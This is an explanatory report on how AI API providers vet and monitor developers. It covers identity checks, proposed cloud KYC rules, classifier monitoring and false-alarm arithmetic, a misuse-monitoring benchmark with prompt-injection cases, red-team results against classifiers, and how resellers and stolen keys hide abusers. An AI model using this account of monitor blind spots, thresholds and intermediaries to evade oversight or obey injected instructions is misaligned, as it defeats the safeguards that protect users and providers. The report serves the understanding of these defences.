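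Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. These details would be enough to identify a company registered in Moscow, but not the Shenzhen parent of the Singapore firm. Anthropic could look the firm up in a company register, but registers differ in what they reveal about owners, and a chain of holding companies can hide the owners from most registers. The ownership rule probably works best against large, well-known groups and companies reluctant to lie to a supplier.

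Checking passports introduces a different error, because a passport shows citizenship, while the published rule restricts access by location and ownership. Under that rule, a Chinese engineer in Berlin who works for a German company may use Claude. Yet Meduza reported in October that users said Anthropic had banned them after they verified with Russian passports. One user with a Chinese passport told EconoTimes of passing a check on October 31 and losing the account after a second check on November 12, while others with Chinese passports said they kept theirs. Anthropic may have had further evidence, such as logins from China, so these reports don't prove that it bans people because of their passports alone. They also concern subscribers more than API developers. By November 12 Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures, so outsiders can't tell how often it shuts out people whom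 its own rules allow.

Developers who build products on Claude also may not give end users access that violates the regions policy, so the homework app could not serve students in Russia. Checking the developer's passport would not show where the students are, and neither would the origin of their requests, which reach Anthropic from the developer's server.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

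Providers make all these checks voluntarily. The main proposals for compulsory checks apply to companies that rent out computing power, and would do less about harmful products than one would expect from their names.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government require cloud companies to know who is using large amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The government and industry would agree on a threshold high enough to cover only the development of the most advanced models, and would adjust it as technology changed. Companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would build up the expertise to run the scheme and seek similar rules abroad, since customers could otherwise rent chips in another country. Egan and Heim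 argue that this allows more precise control than blocking chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

The scheme is aimed at people who build powerful models. The developer of a homework app doesn't rent chips to build one and would be far below any such threshold.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on January 29, 2024, that would require US companies selling infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and similar resources, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, likened it to the KYC rules of other industries. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains most of the banking model. Before opening an account, the company would collect a foreign customer's name,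 address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. The company would need a procedure for refusing the account, or limiting and monitoring its use, if it could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would recheck the information periodically and keep records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks.

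On a plain reading, the rule's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) does not cover an ordinary model API. The definition covers services that provide "fundamental computing resources" and let the customer run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications. Unlike someone who rents a server and can install anything on it, a model API customer sends text to software that the provider chose and runs, and receives text back.

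The boundary is less clear where a provider also lets customers run their own code on its machines. A developer who buys model access from a large cloud company might have to pass the check anyway, because the same account can rent servers. The definition's breadth worried lawyers, and Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it would cover content delivery networks and domain name services. But even if the definition is read broadly, the rule would exempt accounts whose customers and owners are all American once the company had verified this, so an American selling fake reviews could continue after proving their nationality.

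The rule was still a proposal in AGORA's record, which used a copy of the text from March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders, 13984 of 2021 for the identity checks and 14110 of 2023 for the parts about training AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to a presidential notice of March 2026 on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The notice still lists the 2021 order among the measures against foreign cyberattacks, but doesn't mention the proposed rule. Commerce therefore still has its stated authority for the identity checks, but these records show no sign that it has used it.

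Industry opposed the proposal. According to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, some companies objected to the cost and said they already had measures against misuse. The rule might also encourage honest AI developers to move to foreign cloud providers that don't check who their customers are. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that deficiencies in the rule would make it ineffective. Nobody can test these predictions because the rule has not been put into operation.

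### What a verified name is worth

The strongest argument for identity checks is that they make it harder for banned developers to return. Anthropic forbids anyone to evade a ban by opening another account or borrowing one, but without an identity check, a banned developer needs little more than a new email address and another bank card to open a new account. An identity check means the developer also needs somebody else's passport and, often, that person's face. People do sell or lend these, but they cost more than an email address, and whoever supplies them may expose the developer.

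The value of identity checks depends on how many banned developers try to return. Few builders in OpenAI's store replaced a GPT that the company had removed, though losing one GPT is less serious than losing an account. If API developers behave similarly, identity checks mainly hinder the few who persist, and they are also the most likely to pay to use someone else's passport.

Verifying a customer's name also makes the contract easier to enforce, because an invented company can't be held to its promise to take responsibility for what its end users do. If a product hurts someone, a provider that has checked a passport and a company register can tell a court who built it. The Commerce Department gave a similar reason for its cloud rule, which was partly meant to help police obtain records about foreign customers.

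These checks tell a provider little about the product. The honest but careless maker of the homework app would pass every check without the tutor becoming any safer. The checks also don't cover people who abuse someone else's product. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI verifies organisations, not individual users. She called the check a "baby step" and warned that criminals hijack the credentials of people who have already passed. A thief using a verified firm's API key would appear in OpenAI's records under that firm's name. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe viewed the check more favourably, as a simple way to track people who use models for disinformation without building a new system.

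Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that identity checks reduce harmful products. Both could report how many banned developers tried to return before and after the checks began. OpenAI could also compare misuse of models that require verification with misuse of models that don't, although offenders may just have moved to the models that don't. Forrester plausibly predicts, in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, that the checks will deter hackers and make it easier to connect one person's activity across accounts.

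The checks may also be better suited to stopping people from copying models than to stopping harmful products. When OpenAI introduced verification, it did not tell IT Brew which threats had prompted it, but Bloomberg had recently reported that people believed to be connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Anthropic's concern about start-up and research accounts also arose from attempts to copy its models. OpenAI guards its newest models most closely, as a company worried about copying would. To stop harmful products, a company would also want to know who was running, for example, a companion app for teenagers on a cheap, older model.

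The evidence that legitimate developers are shut out is anecdotal. In the thread *API access to the GPT-5 model*, a developer who had completed verification and reached the fourth spending tier still could not use GPT-5. After a third failed attempt to fix the problem, the developer announced a move to competitors' models. The cause may have been a technical fault or an undisclosed refusal, and the developer had no way to find out because OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions. Such threads show that the problem occurs but not how often, because people who complain on a forum aren't a representative sample of applicants.

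Forrester also expects some users to switch to providers that don't ask for identification, or to download a model and run it themselves. Developers of harmful products can avoid the check either way, and if they run the model themselves, no provider can see their traffic.

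## Monitoring API traffic

When OpenAI stopped reviewing applications, it said it would monitor their traffic instead. Monitoring continues for as long as a product runs, so it might catch a tutoring app that later turns into something else. Software does nearly all the reading because there is too much traffic for people to read. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

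A classifier scores each request, and the provider adds up the scores by end user and by developer. A high enough total triggers a closer check, and staff review the cases that remain after that.

### From one score to an account under review

OpenAI introduced its current checks with GPT-5. It sorts requests by risk. If a student asks the homework app how a virus gets into a cell, the request should be rated low. A single high rating would not end the developer's access, but if requests from the developer's organisation repeatedly reach high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

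OpenAI doesn't say in its guide how many requests count as "repeatedly". Dishonest developers could use a published number to work out how much misuse they could get away with, but without one, it's hard for an honest developer to tell how close the app is to the limit.

Some checks take place before the end user sees an answer. Models usually stream their answers a few words at a time, but if OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold the answer back while it runs more checks. It then either starts streaming or stops the request without sending any text. A wrongly suspected user waits a few extra seconds, and OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during these delays.

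Newer models have more layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time and runs automated systems that look across conversations for patterns that would not be visible at any single moment. The systems that look across conversations are the most relevant to detecting harmful products.

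An account's record can also change how OpenAI treats later requests from that account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, and the monitoring systems use more context for high-risk users.

### Telling a bad user from a bad product

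Safety identifiers let OpenAI keep a separate count for each student who uses the homework app. When OpenAI is highly confident that a student has committed a violation, it blocks that student's identifier, and later requests with that identifier return an error.

For OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, the identifier also affects whom OpenAI suspends. If an organisation sends no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A developer with many users therefore has a strong reason to send identifiers.

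User identifiers distinguish people only as reliably as the developer's own accounts do. If a student blocked from a homework app signs up again with another email address, they get a new identifier, so OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead, which may change with each visit. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. If the homework app answers questions through one API and draws diagrams through another, the developer must send the same identifier to both, or the student will appear to be two different users.

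OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so the developer would have to give a wrongly blocked student a new code.

The published scheme, which is OpenAI's most detailed account of monitoring, is also limited to a few severe dangers and leaves out most of the harms that a consumer product might do. According to OpenAI's guide, the company may currently restrict identifiers over risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity, and its separate cybersecurity checks work in a similar way. OpenAI does not say in either case what would happen to a student who used the tutor to write abusive messages about a classmate, although its usage policies still apply to that student.

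Anthropic similarly lets developers send it hashed user IDs, so that it can locate violations more precisely. It also suggests that developers do some of the monitoring themselves, for example by running a moderation tool on prompts before they reach Claude, suspending repeat offenders, or limiting end users to a fixed set of prompts. On Azure, Microsoft offers developers a report listing end users who show a pattern of abuse, but this also depends on the user information that developers send. These measures help honest developers whose products attract bad users, but they don't stop developers who are themselves malicious, since those developers would be the ones receiving the reports.

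### How Google, Microsoft and Anthropic monitor

Google's automated systems scan Gemini API traffic for violations such as harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google counts violations by project, the unit under which a developer groups API keys and settings, and its published description doesn't mention identifiers for individual end users. If a project is consistently suspicious, Google may pass it to staff, who use written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's classification. Google may also email the developer to understand the use case. The reply can provide information that isn't in the traffic, although the developer can lie.

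Microsoft's content filters act on each request as the model answers it, while its abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour. When judging a customer, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, so a few very serious prompts might count as much as many mild ones.

When a customer's traffic shows signs of abuse, Microsoft may sample the prompts and answers. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and people review it if necessary. Employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. Microsoft has approved some customers to opt out of human review, though automated review may continue.

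Sampling works well against a product whose whole business is harmful. If 5% of an app's requests broke the rules, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, but if only one request in 10,000 did, the sample would almost certainly include none. Sampling is therefore reasonable for a provider that mainly wants to judge the product, but the provider has to rely on filters to catch rare and serious abuse.

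Anthropic uses prompted or specially trained versions of Claude as classifiers and can run several at once, each for a particular kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer Claude's response. Anthropic stops Claude from answering only in a narrow set of cases. It also matches uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material, but it describes this check as running on its own products, which would leave out images sent through a developer's app.

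Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes counting violations by both users and customers, with thresholds that trigger automated actions or reviews. Staff decide edge cases and audit the classifiers. The three companies' descriptions explain how each system is meant to work, but they don't include error rates, so they don't show how well it works.

### What the system prompt adds

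The system prompt may reveal that a business is generating fake reviews. If the developer tells the model to write as a hotel guest who stayed last weekend, and to change the guest's name and home town every time, the reviews are fake even if each one looks ordinary. A product usually sends the same instructions with every request, so reading them once can help a provider interpret thousands of responses.

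Context can also ease suspicion about a product, since a question about dangerous doses of a painkiller might be worrying in a homework app but routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists. A new system prompt can reveal an undisclosed change to the product.

A dishonest developer can write a bland system prompt, so an innocent-looking prompt deserves less weight than an incriminating one. But an incriminating prompt can also mislead, since a firm that trains hotel staff to answer complaints might ask for invented guest reviews as practice material.

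### Why most flags can be wrong

The main difficulty in monitoring is that harmful requests can be so rare that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would flag 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

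The classifier therefore flags 950 harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, or about 50,000. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 51,000 flagged requests are harmful. Reviewing all of the flagged requests at a minute each would take about 850 hours.

A classifier that caught every harmful request would barely help, since it would add only 50 correct flags. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and 16% of its flags would be correct.

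The assumed rate of harm, 10 requests in 100,000, is plausible. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns in ChatGPT conversations with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break its harassment policy. For forbidden sexual content, the estimate was about 70 in 100,000, and at that rate about 12% of the example's flags would be right. OpenAI got these figures by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelling the results automatically. The figures count forbidden answers, so they leave out harmful requests that the model refused. They also come from ChatGPT, and the rate of harm across products on the API could be higher or lower.

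This problem often doesn't show up in test results because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would raise 950 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, and look nearly perfect. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety API, therefore also calculates what share of flags would be right if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. Even 1% is 100 times the rate in the earlier example, and at 1% about two-thirds of that classifier's flags would be right.

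*SITO* also takes the useful precaution of calculating with the upper end of the plausible range for false alarms and the lower end for harm caught. Otherwise, a classifier that raised no false alarms in a small test would appear to be right every time it flagged something. For example, a classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, double the rate assumed above.

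### Why totals by developer help

The number of flags on an account can be strong evidence of misuse, even though a single flag is weak evidence that a request is harmful. An innocent developer who sends 1,000 requests should expect about 5 flags. If 5% of a developer's 1,000 requests are harmful, the classifier catches about 47 of the 50 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 5 of the rest, for a total of about 52 flags.

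If the errors are independent, the two accounts are easy to tell apart. The innocent account would have about a one in three million chance of reaching 20 flags, and the harmful one would almost always have more. Suppose 10,000 developers sent 1,000 requests each, making up the 10 million, and 20 of these developers sent all the harmful requests. A threshold of 20 flags would normally pick out only those 20 developers, so staff would have 20 accounts to examine instead of 51,000 requests.

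Safety identifiers help for the same reason. Suppose one student sends the homework app 20 requests, 5 of them harmful, and no other user sends any harmful requests. In 1,000 requests, the app would collect about 10 flags instead of 5, but roughly one innocent app in 30 would reach that total by chance. If the provider counted each student's flags separately, this student would have nearly 5 in 20 requests, compared with an expected 0.1 for an innocent student. The identifier therefore helps the provider detect the abuse and lets it block only the person responsible.

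Misuse spread over many requests is harder to catch, because each part can look harmless when a classifier scores it alone.

### When false alarms cluster

These calculations use the same false-alarm rate for all harmless requests, but the rate is higher for a penetration-testing firm, whose staff ask about software flaws all day. A classifier might wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless traffic overall but 10% of this firm's. In 1,000 requests, the firm would get 100 flags, about twice as many as the developer with 5% harmful traffic.

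More data would only make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion. After 10,000 requests, the firm would have about 1,000 flags, far too many to explain by chance. A poisons-information service or a helpline for abuse victims could face the same problem, because their work involves the words that the classifier flags.

OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research and defensive work while it calibrates them. For GPT-6 Astra, it also warned of false alarms in work not directly related to security and in long-running AI agent tasks. For developers, the misuse and misalignment checks on that model overlap because either can stop their product.

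A provider that knows what a customer does can handle clustered errors better, for example by comparing a security firm with other security firms instead of with tutoring apps. Special access programmes for cybersecurity and biology provide some of this information, and Anthropic lets some users reach models whose answers its real-time classifiers don't restrict. But a provider that knows a customer only by an API key and a credit card has no suitable group to compare it with.

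Missed harm can also be concentrated in one language or category. A classifier that catches 95% of harm on average might catch very little in that language or category, and a product confined to it would never reach the threshold. An average doesn't show these gaps, which is a good reason to report results separately by category, as *SITO* does.

### Summaries for the reviewers

Some harmful products raise no flags until someone looks at their traffic as a whole. Anthropic faced this problem when it let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and the click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with the problem.

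A language model first condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can read them together, usually for one user at a time, and describe the overall pattern. It rates how harmful the pattern is and cites the exchanges that best support its conclusion.

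Reviewers read the report first. If it suggests a violation, they read the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because a model could make an ordinary customer look like a criminal by selecting five alarming exchanges out of 5,000.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. The most important measure for judging a developer is how often the final classification of a user agrees with that of human reviewers. Sumers and colleagues measured this too, but they give no figures and say only that the reports were highly reliable.

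The method can find harms that nobody listed in advance because the model is told to report anything plainly harmful. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although Anthropic's specification did not mention them. A classifier trained on known categories might have missed these attempts. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is encouraging about early use of the feature, but the monitoring may have missed other misuse.

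The people who review flagged traffic do not have to work for the provider. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a service in which Anthropic's software analyses traffic over time and sends its flags to the customer's own staff. Many of the customers, such as banks, have rules about who may see their data. Anthropic argues that the software must connect sessions and accounts because serious misuse can involve many of them, and that a person still adds value by clearing false alarms.

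A bank's security team is well placed to decide whether an employee's odd requests are legitimate, because it knows the person's job and can ask about them. Sending flags to the customer therefore suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as when a thief uses stolen credentials. If the customer's own product were the problem, the flags would go to the people responsible for it.

### The October 2026 misuse monitoring benchmark

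A provider has to decide how much of a conversation its monitor should read and what the monitor should judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools.

The benchmark covers two threats. In the first, the user pursues a harmful goal over the course of a conversation. The benchmark includes 582 of these conversations, 583 harmless ones for comparison and a harder set of another 582. In the second, the user is innocent, but an email or web page that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. The benchmark includes 2,828 conversations of this kind, and the agent ignores the instruction in some of them. Another 1,644 conversations match a harmful one until the agent refuses to continue.

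In fourteen of the set-ups, a language model scored suspicion from 1 to 10, with different instructions in each. The other three used Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, ready-made models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Pramod and colleagues measured how many harmful conversations each monitor flagged while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. Four of the set-ups performed as follows with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, as the monitor.

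| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful user goal caught | Malicious instruction caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 96% | No setting within the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | Over 99% |
| Quotations picked out by another step | The quoted passages | 93% | Over 99% |

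Reading the whole conversation clearly helps a monitor catch harmful users. Once the conversation includes other people's text, what the monitor judges matters just as much. A monitor that judged overall intent could not tell whether the agent had obeyed a malicious instruction in that text or ignored it. At any setting that flagged anything, it flagged at least 63% of the harmless conversations. When told to judge the agent's action instead, it caught harmful users almost as well as before and distinguished obeyed instructions from ignored ones almost perfectly.

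The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Against harmful users, the set-ups that judged actions managed this in only 33% to 50% of cases, mostly because they flagged too early. Early flags are a serious problem for a provider that blocks requests in real time, but they matter less for one that gathers evidence about a developer over several weeks.

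On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. But a provider may still want them, because a developer whose traffic is full of refused requests for malware is worth investigating.

The 10% limit allows many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 94% of them and flagged 10% of the rest would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

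The results also call for caution because the main monitor was the same model that wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, although the researchers repeated parts of the test with other models. The conversations are fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the monitor. The benchmark is therefore best used to compare monitor designs. Its most useful finding for providers is that a small change in what a monitor judges can matter more than how much it reads.

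### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has published the best measurements from a real service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages to save money. First, a detector called a probe, which needs very little extra computation, uses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system sends it to a separate classifier that needs more computation, then combines the two scores.

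From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which records what the system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. For every 10 million requests, that would be 550,000 sent to the second stage and 5,000 flagged. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about a tenth of the rate in the illustrative calculation. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flags were right.

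The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its first such classifiers. Its own comparison of four systems shows a smaller gain, since the previous generation would have refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs would have refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The larger advance was in computing, as the final system needed only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation used. A provider that can check every request with so little extra computing has less reason to check only some of them.

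Testers also found only one serious weakness in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No tester got answers to all eight at the required level of detail. For comparison, Anthropic reported that its first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

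One of the intermediate tests supports reading a request and its answer together. The older system checked them separately, and testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. With a classifier that read the answer in light of the request, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Both counts are small, but the result agrees with the benchmark's finding that reading more of the conversation helps.

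OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage for biology only determines whether the content is about biology, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for attempts to get harmful help. A topic filter is less likely to miss an unusual attack, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

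OpenAI has published less about accuracy. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can get in the way of legitimate users. Nobody can tell how much of the increase is an improvement without knowing how much of the blocked activity was legitimate.

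The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside tester, found that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the API's safeguards were off. SecureBio then tested the released safeguards with harmless, intermediate and high-risk biology questions. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions, through a combination of their training and the safeguards around them. The test measures whether a provider stops dangerous answers, but it involves no developers or products.

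These measurements all concern single exchanges, mostly about weapons or hacking, where experts can write down what a forbidden answer looks like. A provider could publish how many developers its monitoring flagged, how many of those turned out on review to be breaking the rules, and how many harmful products it learned about only from outsiders. Those figures would show whether monitoring has replaced application review as effectively as OpenAI said it would.

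### Harm that depends on who is reading

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who receives them. The same is true of malware, with some exceptions for people who study it. A classifier has a fair chance of detecting this kind of harm because most of the relevant evidence is in the text.

Romantic role-play may break no rule in a companion app for adults, but the same words could do real harm to a fourteen-year-old. A better classifier would not solve this, because the model's responses may be identical in both cases.

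OpenAI has more information about users of its own app than about users of apps built on its API. ChatGPT estimates whether a user may be under 18 and, if so, further restricts sexual content and gore, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. For another developer's companion app, OpenAI may have little beyond the conversation and a safety identifier, which doesn't include the user's age.

The model can respond to hints in the conversation that the user is a child. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, and handles severe cases better when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. But this can't protect a child who gives no hint of their age or claims to be an adult.

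Combining the hints under one identifier would give a better estimate of a user's age, just as combining flags gives a better estimate of misuse. But the provider would have to analyse a child's conversations over weeks.

The developer of a companion app can judge its users' ages much better than the API provider can, because it can ask for a date of birth at sign-up and knows where it advertises. If it chooses not to ask, the app's traffic may look like that of any adult service, even when most of its users are schoolchildren. Parents and teachers are likely to notice that children are using the app before the provider does.

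## Resellers, routers and shared or stolen accounts

Counting flags by developer works only if the provider knows which developer sent each request. Many developers have no account with the provider and instead buy access from an intermediary, which usually sends all its customers' requests through its own accounts. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the intermediary's customers share one key, so OpenAI sees one caller and can act only against the shared key if one customer abuses the model.

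### How one bad customer disappears

Suppose an intermediary has 1,000 customers who each send 1,000 requests, and 5% of one customer's requests are harmful. The classifier from the earlier example would flag about 52 of that customer's requests and about 5 of an innocent customer's. That difference would be easy to see if each customer had its own account.

The provider sees only the intermediary's total of about 5,047 flags. If every customer were innocent, it would expect 5,000, and the total would exceed 5,047 by chance about one time in four. The provider therefore cannot reliably tell from the total that there is a bad customer, although the classifier works as well as before.

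The intermediary knows which customer sent each request, so it could do the counting itself. It could also attach a safety identifier to each request, as Vercel's gateway allows, and the provider could then again compare 52 flags with 5. But an intermediary's customer may be a developer with thousands of end users. If the homework app bought access through an intermediary that gave the whole app one identifier, blocking that identifier because of one phisher would cut off every student.

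### Who holds the records

A provider's ability to detect and stop misuse depends on how the customer got access. Large cloud companies sell other firms' models with permission. On Azure, Microsoft signs the contract with the customer and does the filtering, monitoring and human review itself. OpenAI would probably have to rely on Microsoft to suspend an Azure customer.

Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products built that way. It reserves the right to limit or end their access. But the cloud company opens the account and takes the payment, so it is better placed to notice a false name or a suspicious card. When the login software company Okta found resellers who appeared to be exploiting free credits for start-ups, it reported them to Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, which offer such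 credits.

A model router gives developers one interface and one bill for models from many companies. OpenRouter, the best-known router, offers more than 300 models and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add money to their accounts, according to Huxiu. Huxiu also cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that more than five million developers use OpenRouter. A router has a reputation to protect and keeps ordinary customer records, so it can investigate abuse if it chooses to.

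An unauthorised reseller also knows its customers, at least by their payments, but has strong reason to hide that information from the provider. The provider can close the reseller's accounts when it finds them, but it can't ban the customers because it doesn't know who they are.

When someone steals a developer's key, the provider records all of the thief's requests under the developer's name. Cancelling the key stops the thief, but it also stops the developer's product until the developer installs a new key. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to report unauthorised access promptly after becoming aware of it, and a developer may first learn of it from an unexpected bill. Microsoft has also sued people over access sold through stolen keys.

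| Route | Who can link requests to a customer | Who enforces the rules | Whom the provider can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The cloud company | Mainly the cloud company | The customer, probably through the cloud company |
| Model router | The router, and partly the provider if it receives safety identifiers | The router and the provider | The router's account, or one identifier |
| Unauthorised reseller | Only the reseller | The provider | The accounts it finds, but not the people behind the requests |
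| Stolen key | Often nobody, because the requests carry the victim's name | The provider, with the victim's help | The key, which also stops the victim's product |

### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI announced its approval rule for intermediaries on October 21, 2026, a month before the rule took effect, and gave model routers and AI gateways as examples of intermediaries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

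Under the announcement, approved services must also apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and address what they find, and coordinate enforcement. The usage policy contains only the approval requirement and the exemption for apps, so the details are presumably in each service's agreement with OpenAI.

Sources differ on what the enforcement duty requires. EconoTimes describes it as aligning enforcement across services, and Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese news brief, says only that partners must coordinate enforcement. Huxiu interprets the duty much more strictly, to mean that a user banned from one service may not use another.

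A shared ban would make the rule far more useful, since a customer who loses access at one router can otherwise sign up with another. It would also be hard to run. Safety identifiers wouldn't be enough, because the same customer would have a different code at each service unless the services all scrambled the same email address in the same way. The services would have to exchange information about people they had banned, and someone would have to handle appeals from people banned by mistake.

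According to Huxiu, OpenAI justified the rule by distinguishing between two kinds of protection. Those built into the model, such as trained refusals, remain in place whoever sells access. Others, such as monitoring and investigations, depend on systems and people around the model. A router can unintentionally weaken the second kind by forwarding requests without identifying who sent them. Huxiu also sees a commercial motive, since cheap resellers compete with OpenAI's own sales.

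Approving routers also helps OpenAI detect unauthorised resellers. An honest router sends the same mix of unrelated system prompts that can reveal an unauthorised reseller. Once OpenAI knows which accounts belong to approved routers, it has more reason to investigate other accounts with that pattern.

The homework app doesn't need approval, because its students reach the model only through the tutor. A chat app would be harder to classify if it let people choose among OpenAI's models, write their own system prompts and pay by the message. Such an app has features of its own, but it sells something close to direct access. The exemption protects apps that merely use a model to power their features, so OpenAI could require approval for an app like this.

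Explicit permissions in existing agreements remain in effect, according to OpenAI's summary of the changes. A company whose contract already allows it to sell access may therefore not need to apply again.

Neither that summary nor the usage policy names a service that OpenAI has approved or refused. In October, Huxiu considered OpenRouter the most likely to pass. It expected b.ai, a router that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026, to have much more trouble. By early July, b.ai had more than two million users and had processed as many as 18.69 billion tokens in a day. Its customers log in with blockchain accounts and pay anonymously, which Huxiu considers incompatible with the new duties.

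The conflict may be only partial. OpenAI's identifiers are pseudonymous, so b.ai could assign a code to each blockchain account, count violations and block the code without knowing anyone's name. But it would struggle to keep a banned customer from returning with a new account, and it could tell an investigator little about who had built a harmful product.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI has promised to reconsider a restriction if the service resolves the original concern, but has given few details about how this will work. A small router that fails the review could lose much of its business, so the appeals process matters as much as the approval criteria.

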